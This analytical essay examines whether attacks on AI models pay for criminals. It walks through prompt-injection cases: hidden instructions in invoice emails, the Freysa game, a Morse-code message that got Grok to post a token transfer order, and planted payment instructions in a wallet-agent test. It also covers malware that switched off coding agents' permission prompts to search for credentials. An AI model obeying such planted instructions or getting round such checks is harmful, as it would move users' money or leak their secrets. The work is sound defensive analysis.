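Prompt injection can be worth much more to a criminal who adds it to an existing fraud. In email, criminals have so far used it mainly to hide phishing from AI security tools. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real emails were meant to make these tools judge a message harmless. Criminals have also borrowed methods from prompt injection research for ordinary phishing. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible text characters, a trick this research had made popular.

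*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The senders posed as senior executives of the target company and wrote mostly to its financial controllers. The emails also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent that handled the controller's mail to forward the message and the invoice to an address that appeared to belong to the company's accounts-payable department.

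If the agent obeyed, the invoice would arrive from the controller's own mailbox, which might make it look approved. The agent would need only permission to forward email, not a bank card. Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no case in which the instruction worked.

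Prompt injection has no complete technical fix, according to Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Companies can reduce the risk by removing invisible characters before a model reads an email and by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. They can also guard against this fraud by phoning suppliers to check invoices, which would work whether a person or an agent had forwarded the message.

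The fraudster already has the fake invoice, a list of targets and a way to collect the money, so very few extra payments would justify adding the instruction. If half of an $88,000 payment were lost during cash-out, the remaining $44,000 would pay for a $150-a-month tool for more than 24 years.

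## Thefts from agents that hold wallets or credentials

An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can send money directly to a thief, and an agent that stores passwords can reveal them, and criminals already buy and sell passwords. The thief therefore avoids much of the difficulty of turning an attack into money, and that difficulty is why poisoning a filter or copying a model is so unrewarding. Since late 2024, a few people have talked agents into sending them cryptocurrency. But the largest theft so far involving an AI tool began with malicious software and a fake job interview.

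### Persuading an agent to send its coins

If an AI agent operates a cryptocurrency wallet, a thief may only need to persuade the agent to send away the contents.

Freysa, a game released on 22 November 2024, let players pay to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a pool of the cryptocurrency ether. Anyone who persuaded the agent to transfer the pool could keep it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The operators added 70% of the fees to the pool.

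The first 481 messages failed. In the 482nd, the winner convinced the agent that its function for approving transfers also handled incoming money, then offered to donate $100. When the agent used the function to accept the donation, it sent away the whole pool, worth $47,316. This was not theft because, under the rules, players were supposed to trick the agent into sending the money.

The players as a group paid more than the prize was worth. At the published prices, the 482 messages cost:

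$10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) ÷ 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

The 195 participants shared this cost, so the winner could still make a large profit. A lone thief who needed as many attempts at the same prices would have lost more than $5,000.

Most agents don't charge strangers for each message, so a thief could try hundreds of times for almost nothing. But Freysa's players had advantages that a thief usually lacks. Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code. The operators also had no reason to block people for trying to trick it.

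A theft of this kind took place in May 2026. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on the social network X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's posts alone controlled it.

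CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* reconstructs the theft from posts and transaction records:

1. Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that expanded what it could do on Bankr. Other reports say the attacker had sent the token as a gift.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok replied in public with a plain English version, which told Bankr's bot to send the attacker three billion DRB, a cryptocurrency worth a tiny fraction of a cent per token.
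4. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The original Morse message has disappeared from X, so its exact wording is uncertain.

Grok did little more than decode a message, as it might for anyone who asked. The more serious flaw was in Bankr's software, which carried out whatever orders Grok posted. Bankr's developer said an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of trick, but a later rewrite lacked this protection. The theft still counts as a model-level attack because the attacker got the model to write the order and post it from Grok's account. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the payment even if Grok had written the same reply.

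QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that audits cryptocurrency software, classifies a $170,000 loss at Bankr that month as a case of compromised keys. If this is the same theft, that label conflicts with the other accounts, in which nobody stole a key.

The tokens were worth about $174,000 when they left the wallet, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The attacker moved them to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. But Bankr's developer later said 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute. If the attacker kept the remaining 20%, they made about $35,000.

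Nobody has explained why the attacker returned so much. Cryptocurrency payments are irreversible but public, and the second wallet had a readable name attached, so the attacker may have feared that someone would trace the money. CryptoSlate reports that some of the tokens may have served as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

### A break-in and a mistake

In March 2025, AIXBT, an automated account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000. Its maintainer said an intruder had gained access to the dashboard that controls the agent, and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent itself. An intruder with that access could give the model orders as its operator, without having to trick it. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) left open whether the loss was a scam or a break-in.

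*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper about prompt injection, nevertheless cites the incident through a news headline that described the agent as "scammed". A count of thefts based on headlines would include AIXBT among the agents tricked by messages, but by the maintainer's account it should be grouped with thefts that use stolen passwords.

A stranger asked another agent, Lobstar Wilde, for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and it sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which were worth far more. There was no sign of an attack, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that reports described the transfer as an error. A thief can't count on such a mistake, though asking many agents for a small gift would take little effort.

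Estimates of the tokens' value vary widely. The operator put it at about $450,000, and Live Bitcoin News put it at $250,000. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that gives $442,000. Obscure tokens often have few buyers, so selling a large holding quickly can push down the price. The attacker who took Grok's tokens may therefore have received less than $174,000 for them, before returning most of the money.

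### Planted orders for newer models

Agents running on newer models resisted most planted instructions in a small test described in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026). Two of Anthropic's models operated a cryptocurrency wallet on a private test network. Each model tried ten tasks once, and six of the tasks contained a planted instruction.

| Planted instruction | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
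| Pay an invoice at the attacker's address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Trade through a fake pool of tokens | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Pay an extra "fee" | Made the trade without paying it | Declined the whole task |
| Claim free tokens through an offer that empties the wallet | Declined | Tried, but a safety filter blocked it |
| Transfer ownership to the attacker | Declined | Tried, but a safety filter blocked it |
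| Deposit money in a fake service for moving coins between networks | Proposed the deposit | Proposed the deposit |

The models tried to follow the planted instruction in four of 12 cases, but no money would have left the wallet because a list of approved recipients stopped both deposits. The researchers had told the agents that they were on a test network, which may have made them either more careful or less careful than usual. Each task was attempted only once, so the results also can't show how often a given trick works.

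Still, the fake deposit service fooled both models with instructions that appeared in what looked like ordinary technical documentation. A thief who discovered this could drop the other five tricks and use that one on every wallet agent that might read the page.

### Passwords on programmers' computers

Few agents have a wallet, but many coding agents can read the files on a programmer's computer. Those files often include keys to cloud accounts and passwords used to publish software, and sometimes a cryptocurrency wallet.

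In August 2025, thieves exploited a flaw in the automated build system of Nx, a free toolkit for building software, and stole a password for publishing new versions. They then published altered versions of Nx. When a programmer installed one, a hidden program searched the computer for valuable files. If it found an AI coding tool such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, it told the tool to help with the search and switched off its usual requests for permission.

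This was ordinary malicious software using AI as a search tool. The thieves' program was already running on the victim's computer, so they didn't have to plant text for an agent to find. With the AI tools, they didn't need to write rules for every place a wallet might be. Some of the tools refused, but the program also collected access keys by conventional means.

The thieves uploaded what they found to public pages on the victims' GitHub accounts, where other criminals could take it too. How much anyone earned from the files is unknown. A thief with a wallet file can steal the coins if they can also get the password, and access to a company's cloud account is useful for extortion.

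An attack in February 2026 on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with a different AI assistant, which Cline's developers used to sort problem reports. Anyone could file a report, and instructions in its title could make the assistant run commands. This gave an attacker a way to reach the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline. A security researcher described the weakness publicly, and about a week later somebody published an unauthorised version.

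The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, files and online accounts. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and there is no sign that the attacker used it to steal anything. But the attacker could have included a password-stealing program instead, as the Nx thieves had done six months earlier.

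Both attacks spread through software that programmers already trusted. The Nx thieves got their publishing password through a conventional software flaw, while Cline's attacker got one by having a model read a sentence. That sentence was easy to write once the researcher had explained the weakness. To find the weakness alone, an attacker would have had to study how Cline's developers published their software, which takes much the same skills as the attack on Nx.

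Agents sometimes leak passwords without being attacked. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) describes a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent ran there for two months and sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. A criminal who broke into that website could have taken the login details and map without contacting the agent.

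### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw and similar agents with skills, which are add-ons containing written instructions, code or both for a particular task. Publishing a malicious skill is a little like publishing a phone app that steals passwords, except that the agent may already have permission to use the victim's accounts.

The security company ESET (2026) scanned skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026.

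| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (3%) |
| Blocked as malicious | About 600 (1%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The number of malicious skills rose fivefold, but the number of skills scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell by two thirds. Part of the increase therefore reflects the growth of the repositories and of ESET's scanning. A user who picks a skill at random became less likely to get a malicious one, though thieves may promote their skills more actively than honest developers do.

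ESET's "malicious" label covers more than theft. One blocked skill read the user's API key from a file and used Google's Gemini to assess videos. ESET blocked it because its developers could alter it to send themselves the key or run their own tasks at the user's expense. Such theft is plausible because stolen AI access has a resale market, but the example describes only a possible future theft.

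Other skills in the malicious group help a user attack computer networks. They collect passwords or gain lasting control of a system with programs that ransomware gangs also use. The person who installs such a skill may be a criminal or a security tester with permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) also distinguishes tools that criminals plant for unsuspecting users from tools that they offer to other attackers. ESET's total of 3,000 includes both kinds, so fewer than 3,000 are aimed at unsuspecting users.

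Some malicious skills work by manipulating the model. ESET saw skills that use prompt injection to override the user's instructions, and others that change the agent's behaviour gradually before their purpose becomes apparent. The gradual approach might let a thief wait until the agent has access to something valuable. Other skills simply download and run malicious software, much as if a careless user had opened an infected file.

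ESET also describes a skill called Credit Claw, which lets an agent buy goods through Amazon, Shopify and other services. ESET doesn't call it malicious, but warns that a harmful update could redirect the purchases to an attacker. The thief would then need a delivery address and someone to buy the goods, whereas a skill that steals wallet passwords gives direct access to the coins.

Criminals can profit from the popularity of agents without attacking a real one. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that posed as an AI trading agent and replaced the cryptocurrency wallets in the victim's browser with fake copies that sent the passwords to the attackers. Between January and May 2026, Kaspersky found more than 15,000 samples of malicious software posing as agents, some of which imitated OpenClaw, according to Business Recorder's *January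 to May 2026* (2026). The samples included programs for stealing bank details and for spying on the user, both of which criminals were selling long before AI agents were widely known.

### The Binance theft

The largest of these thefts hit Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's own report, which describes months of preparation.

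In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant passwords. But the thieves had learned who worked on the team that maintained its wallets.

In September, somebody approached another engineer through a legitimate job site and arranged interviews with a fake company. The engineer downloaded an "assignment" that replaced a normal programming tool with one the thieves could control. In October, the thieves used the engineer's computer to reach an AI tool inside Binance.

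Hegelich and colleagues report that the thieves then used the AI tool to compromise two more wallet engineers and obtain a key for installing software on Binance's servers. This let them reach the service that authorises payments from wallets connected to the internet. After that, they approved 50 delegations, which let a program act on behalf of a wallet on the Ethereum network.

The thieves gave the AI tool orders from the computer of an employee with access to it, and the tool had broad permissions. The published accounts contain no sign that anyone fooled a model. Hegelich and colleagues quote a description of such a tool as "a remote-administration system with a chat window". A conventional administration tool with the same permissions might have worked just as well for the thieves.

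Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, describes the causes more fairly than Landymore's headline, which attributes the theft to employees' use of AI to write code. The headline fits the first step, because the employee in June was trying to install an AI tool, but the malicious advertisement could have offered any popular program. The fake interview in September had nothing to do with AI coding.

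The thieves took control of cryptocurrency, so they didn't need to sell a model or a database. Hegelich and colleagues describe the $6.3 billion as "impacted", which doesn't necessarily mean the thieves earned that much. Spending billions in stolen coins requires laundering them while exchanges and investigators watch the wallets. If the thieves could keep only 1%, they would still have $63 million.

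Hegelich and colleagues argue from such cases that many failures of coding agents are old software problems that agents make faster to exploit. They have an interest in this conclusion because they propose a system that checks an agent's permissions separately from the model. The conclusion fits the Binance and Nx cases well but the Cline case less well, because the attacker there needed a model to act on a stranger's text. Even so, tighter permissions would have limited what that text could achieve.

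### Easier to sell, but not always to keep

In these thefts, the attackers mostly took things that other criminals already know how to use.

| Case | How it began | Did the attacker fool a model? | What the attacker got | Route to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Paid messages | Yes, within the rules | $47,316 in ether | Prize paid directly |
| AIXBT | Access to a dashboard | No, according to its maintainer | About $100,000 in ether | Already spendable |
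| Grok and Bankr | A public message | Partly | About $174,000 in tokens | Sold at once, but 80% returned |
| Nx | An altered software package | No | Access keys and wallet files | Theft of coins, or extortion |
| Cline | A problem report | Yes | Power to publish software | None known |
| Binance | Malicious software and a fake interview | No sign of it | Control of about $6.3 billion | Cryptocurrency, which still needs laundering |

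The $3 licence scam is missing from the table because nobody has shown that a real agent paid.

The thieves who took coins largely avoided the cash-out problem. But stealing cryptocurrency by any method has this advantage, and Binance's attackers benefited from it without fooling a model. The theft from Grok's wallet is the only one of these cases in which the attacker fooled a model and got money, and that attacker apparently returned most of it.

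An attacker who can reach an agent cheaply may still find it hard to steal money. In the two-cent test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, the planted text got past the bank's filters against prompt injection because it resembled an ordinary transaction description, according to Vissers and Van hamme. The resulting phishing message was a fake request to log in again.

If each customer who fell for this were worth $75 to a thief after cash-out, as in the hypothetical phishing campaign, one victim in 3,750 would cover the cost of the transfers (treating a euro as equal to a dollar). The thief would need money mules to turn the stolen bank login into cash, but the $75 already assumes that half the money is lost in this step.

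The share of stolen money a thief can keep also makes a large difference to attacks on wallet agents. Suppose the hypothetical crew spends ten days of skilled work, costing $4,000, on an agent whose wallet holds $174,000, and has a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Share kept | Expected takings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8,700 | $4,700 |
| 20%, as the attacker on Grok's wallet may have done | $3,480 | $520 loss |

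At a 50% share, the crew would need about 13 such targets in three months to match the $60,000 it expected from phishing, before allowing for possible punishment. It would have trouble finding 13 agents with that much money and no spending limit. The crew also couldn't reuse the Morse code trick on Grok, because Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account.

Programmers' computers offer far more targets. Access to a company's network sells for $439 on average, so the crew would have to sell access to about 308 companies to match the $135,000 it expected to take from phishing victims. The unauthorised version of Cline had roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours. If it had stolen passwords, one download in 13 would have had to yield saleable access to reach that total. The real proportion might be much lower, because automated systems make many downloads, several programmers may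 work for the same company, and some have no access worth selling.

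## Which changes would make attacks on models pay

The table compares the main attacks on models with business email compromise, an ordinary fraud.

| Attack | Cost | Access needed | Payoff | Delay | Buyer | Reach | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising a scam page | Minutes with an image editor | A website | More victims for an existing scam | Hours | Not needed | One filter | Phisher |
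| Poisoning web data | $60 a year for a foothold, far more for a useful backdoor | Pages that a developer will copy | Uncertain | Months | None known | Everyone who uses the model | Propagandist |
| Extracting private data | Two cents a passage | Queries | Mostly random or public text | Days or weeks | None known | People the attacker can't choose | Researcher |
| Copying a model | Up to millions of queries | Queries | A better model of one's own | Weeks or months | The copier's customers | One model | Rival developer |
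| Planting payment instructions | $0 to $150 a month | A page that agents open | $3 to $5,000 requested, none confirmed | Until an agent visits | Not needed | Every agent that opens the page | Scammer or prankster |
| Tricking an agent with a wallet | A message, plus study of the agent | A way to reach the agent | About $174,000, mostly returned | Minutes | Not needed | One wallet | Lone opportunist |
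| Business email compromise | A mailbox and a money mule | Email | About $123,000 lost per complaint | Days | Not needed | One payment at a time | Criminal group |

Each attack on a model has a weakness that email fraud lacks. Extraction is cheap, but there are no buyers for what it yields. Poisoning can affect millions of people but takes months. Planting instructions for agents is cheap and quick and needs no buyer. Its main weakness is that few agents can pay without a person's approval, and payment companies are now working to let more of them do so.

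### How agents pay

Card networks assume that whoever presents a card is its owner, as tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) points out. Extra security checks make the bank more confident that the owner is present, but they don't cover an owner who is away and has told a program to buy something. Several companies have designed payment schemes for such purchases.

The simplest is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025:

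1. An agent asks an online service for something, such as a search result.
2. The service replies with a price, a payment address and the cryptocurrencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs the payment automatically.
4. The service receives the money and delivers the result.

AI agents can pay for things without anyone opening an account or approving the payment. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a Chainalysis count of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026) puts the total including other blockchains at over 165 million payments, worth more than $50 million. The agents mostly buy answers from AI models, followed by data and searches.

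These sums are tiny by criminal standards. The average payment is about 30 cents, and 87% are ten cents or less. A thief who diverted 1% of all money ever paid through x402 would have about $500,000, roughly the losses from four average cases of business email compromise.

Past payments don't show how much agents could be tricked into spending, though. An agent that usually pays two cents may have $500 in its wallet.

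Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets people delegate larger purchases. Developers can use it with cards or x402, which move the money. In an example from its documentation, someone asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to approve a purchase. If the shopper is present, they see the final order and sign it. If not, they sign limits in advance, called an open mandate. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that order and sends both mandates to the seller and the payment companies, which check that the order is within the limits.

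Ordinary code must do this checking, and the screen where the shopper signs must also work without a language model. A hidden sentence on a web page may trick the agent into treating a $5,000 transfer as part of its job, but code that compares the amount with a $1,000 limit will still reject it.

The limits can cover the price of one purchase, the total budget, the sellers, the items and how often the agent may buy, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A seller who is unsure what the shopper wants can also require the shopper to come back and confirm.

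In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced a scheme that gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa and Mastercard have their own card schemes for agents. Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Visa's agent payments also work in ChatGPT.

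| Scheme | Limits | Approval by a person | Reversing a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Whatever the wallet's developer sets | Not required | No built-in way |
| AP2 | Price, budget, sellers, items and time, if the shopper sets them | For each purchase, or once in advance | Depends on the payment method |
| OpenAI and Stripe | One seller, a maximum amount and a time limit | For each purchase | Card dispute |
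| Visa and Mastercard | Card limits, plus any the shopper sets for the agent | Varies | Card dispute |

Mastercard doesn't expect shoppers to give AI agents much authority soon. Its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that people have to gain confidence in agents by using them. If he is right, the first large group of agents that can pay will mostly make small purchases or ask before buying, which would leave thieves less to gain from attacking them.

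### What signed limits miss

A scam can stay within the limits. Suppose a programmer lets an agent spend up to $20 on software for a task and doesn't list any sellers. The $3 licence for fake software that Zscaler found would pass every check, and the signed mandate would show that the programmer had authorised such a purchase. A list of approved sellers would block the scam, but it would also block useful software from companies the programmer had never heard of.

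The agent also drafts the limits and orders that the shopper signs. If planted text leads it to propose the wrong purchase, the shopper has to notice. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists manipulated agents and forged mandates among the scheme's vulnerabilities.

The rules on who bears the loss are unsettled. An early version of AP2 included a table of evidence for common disputes. If an agent buys blue shoes instead of red ones and the shopper signed the order, the signature shows that the shopper approved the blue shoes. If the agent exceeded the shopper's budget without asking, comparing the order with the mandate would show it. But the table is only a guide, and each payment network sets its own rules.

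A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a purchase. At the panel, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

Liability affects thieves only indirectly. Once they have withdrawn the money, they don't care whether the shopper, the bank or the AI company bears the loss, but a company that bears it has a reason to prevent the next theft. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have both released products for managing the risks of agents and are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

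Quick refund claims can directly stop a fraudster from getting paid. A fraudster who takes card payments needs an account with a payment company, which can withhold the money if enough customers complain before it pays out. With x402, the money reaches the fraudster's wallet at once.

### When a spending cap turns a profit into a loss

Suppose a crew spends $8,000, or 20 days of skilled work, on a website that persuades agents to buy a worthless $60 subscription. In one month, 10,000 agents that can pay visit the site, and 5% of them buy. The crew keeps half the money after fees and laundering:

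10,000 × 5% × $60 × 50% − $8,000 = $7,000

The next table shows how various safeguards change this profit. The last column assumes that automation has cut the cost of preparation to $800. Neither column includes the expected cost of punishment.

| Safeguard | Profit if preparation costs $8,000 | Profit if preparation costs $800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $14,200 |
| Agents can't spend more than $10, so the crew lowers its price to $10 | −$5,500 | $1,700 |
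| Owners must approve each purchase and reject nine in ten | −$6,500 | $700 |
| Refunds take back half of what the crew would have kept | −$500 | $6,700 |
| More resistant models, so only 0.6% of agents buy | −$6,200 | $1,000 |
| Both the $10 cap and approval | −$7,750 | −$550 |

With the higher cost, any one of these safeguards makes the attack lose money. The crew breaks even at a price of $32, so a $50 cap would reduce its profit without removing it. Approval removes the profit only if owners reject at least 47% of the purchases, and people who get 30 requests a day may stop reading them.

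At the lower cost, no single safeguard in the table is enough. But even without safeguards, the crew would earn less than the $20,000 a month that the hypothetical phishing crew in the earlier examples expected. The site might suit someone working alone who has no phishing operation to give up.

### One trick, many products

Many companies build products on the same few models, so an attack that works on one product may work on others. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) notes that many image-recognition systems start from networks trained on the same public collection of pictures. This makes some details of these systems easy to guess.

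Products built from a shared starting point can still differ. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who knew only part of a system's design succeeded at most 33% of the time, versus 100% for those who knew all of it. Still, if the preparation costs the same, an attack that works a third of the time on each of 100 products is worth far more than one that always works on a single product.

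When many agents share a model, defenders can also fix the problem in one place. Suppose a trick costs $4,000 to develop and makes any agent that uses a popular model pay $3 when it visits the thief's page. If 2,000 of these agents visit each day and the thief keeps half the takings, the trick brings in $3,000 a day. After development costs, the thief loses $1,000 if the model's provider fixes the weakness after one day, but makes $17,000 if the fix takes a week.

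Providers have fixed some weaknesses quickly. For example, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after researchers showed how to copy a model's last layer. But a fix may be incomplete, and a company can't update copies of an open model that people run on their own computers. Two of the four models that paid in Zscaler's test were open models from Meta.

A criminal who altered the shared model could reach all these products without having to lure their agents to a page. Raff and colleagues think companies that supply such models are at special risk, because an intruder could use them to attack their customers. The intruder might get in with a stolen password, as in ordinary software supply-chain attacks, and then poison the model.

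### Cheaper attacks

Much of the work of attacking a model is trying variations and keeping those that succeed. An AI agent can do this overnight, so an attack that once took an expert ten days may soon take one day. Google expects more planted instructions as the cost of attacks falls.

A lower cost can make a poor target worth attacking. In the earlier example of an agent whose wallet held $174,000, the crew spent $4,000 and expected to lose $520 if it could keep only 20% of the money. If automation cut the cost by 90%, the crew could expect to make $3,080. It would still need about 20 such wallets every three months to match what it earns from phishing.

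Automation helps some attacks more than others. Someone who poisons web data still has to wait for a developer to train and release a model, and someone who extracts random personal details still has to find a buyer. Developers can also run the same automated search before they release a product and fix what it finds.

### Harder conventional targets

Attacks on models would also become more attractive if ordinary crime paid less. The hypothetical crew expected a profit of $60,000 from phishing and $30,000 from poisoning a fraud filter. If better defences cut its takings from phishing by 22%, the two would be equally profitable.

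But the crew could also turn from phishing to ransomware or business email compromise, so it would choose poisoning only if poisoning paid better than all three. Ransomware gangs have so far responded to falling payments by attacking more victims, not by looking for a new kind of crime.

Raff and colleagues nevertheless warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking its models will eventually become the easiest way in. This could happen to a bank long before it happens to a small shop with weak passwords. A criminal who can choose among millions of victims can still attack the shop instead.

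Agents could also make attacks on models part of conventional crime. Today a fraudster sends a fake invoice to a person. If an agent reads the mail and pays the bills, the fraudster has to fool the agent to get the same money. The fraudster wouldn't need a new buyer or a new way to launder the money, and might think of it as the same job.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Two lines of research analyze these choices formally. In one, Raff and colleagues ask when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool with altered inputs. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. They first published this work in 2023 and presented a later version at an AI ethics conference in 2025.

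Their formula compares the expected cost of errors from a normal model and a robust one. It uses five quantities:

- A is the normal model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when:

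cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. If the normal model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. A company that faces few attacks should therefore accept very little loss of accuracy.

The assumption that both errors cost the same matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic, since a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster sends it abroad. Solving the same equation with unequal costs gives:

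| Cost of an attack error, compared with an ordinary one | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 percentage points |
| 10 times as much | 8.7 percentage points |
| 100 times as much | 47.7 percentage points |

An agent with a wallet may belong in the last row. Its owner can usually return shoes it bought by mistake, but may lose everything in the wallet if the agent obeys a thief.

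Raff and colleagues then sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows about the system:

| Attack | Attacker can only use the model | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and copying | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means good defences exist that don't require a robust model. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person. "Impractical" means the attacker would need too much information for the attack to be worthwhile. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model, for example, could more easily change the patient's record.

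The ratings are the researchers' judgements about an average company, not measured attack rates. They fit most of the criminal cases well, since evasion is the one attack that criminals use routinely. They fit copying less well, as several AI developers have evidently found it worthwhile to copy a general chatbot. For most criminals, though, Raff and colleagues make a good argument against copying. They ask why anyone would steal a model when building one is easier, and point out that copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times.

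### A game between attacker and defender

In Raff and colleagues' formula, the share of inputs that are attacks is a fixed number. A real attacker decides whether to attack after considering the likely defence. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model this as a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The attacker's profit is:

profit = attempts × (s × gain − (1 − s) × loss − cost per attempt) − initial cost

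Here, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The loss from a failed attempt is often close to zero, but it can be higher if the failure helps the defender recognise the attacker's methods.

This loss could matter a lot for attacks on agents, because most attempts fail. In the $60 subscription example, the crew made a $7,000 profit from 10,000 attempts, of which 9,500 failed. If each failure cost the crew 74 cents, perhaps because reports from failed visits led security companies to block the site sooner, the profit would disappear.

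Samsinger and colleagues also show why the quality of a defence matters. In a well-known image-recognition experiment, a defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that it was worth using only if attacks made up at least 17% of the inputs. Raff and colleagues' simpler formula gives a threshold of about 8% for the same loss of accuracy, because it assumes a much more effective defence.

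In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the game to any number of attacks and defences. They tested three model designs, two ways of training them and four attacks in several variations. From the resulting 300 combinations of accuracy, resistance to attack and computation required, they worked out what each side should do under a wide range of conditions.

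They found that a rational attacker may choose low-effort methods that researchers had dismissed as impractical. One is a universal alteration, a single pattern that fools a model on many different pictures. Another is to prepare an attack on the attacker's own model with little computing, then use it on someone else's. This matches what phishers do in practice, where a weaker trick that takes almost no effort can be a better choice than a stronger one that takes weeks.

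They recommend that defenders hide as much about the system as possible. Fenaux reaches a similar conclusion with another game, in which just knowing whether a model has a defence can sometimes help the attacker. But secrecy also means that customers and outside researchers learn less about how safe the system is.

The 2021 game leaves out a criminal's most important alternative, which is to make money from other crimes. In the game, an attacker who refrains earns nothing and still pays the initial cost, so attacking is the better choice whenever it earns more than it costs to carry out. A crew that could earn $60,000 from phishing would need to expect more than that from attacking a model.

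### Assumptions that agents break

Both models suit a system that sorts pictures or emails better than an agent that takes actions. In the game, every successful attack earns the same amount, as when one more spam message gets through. Tricking an agent, however, might earn $3 or empty a wallet, depending on what its owner lets it do. The average gain can therefore mislead a defender, because a few agents with broad permissions may be worth more to a thief than all the others together.

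Attackers also need to know less about the model. Anyone can subscribe to a popular agent or download an open model and practise on it, without knowing its weights or training data. Plain text that works against one model often has some effect on others.

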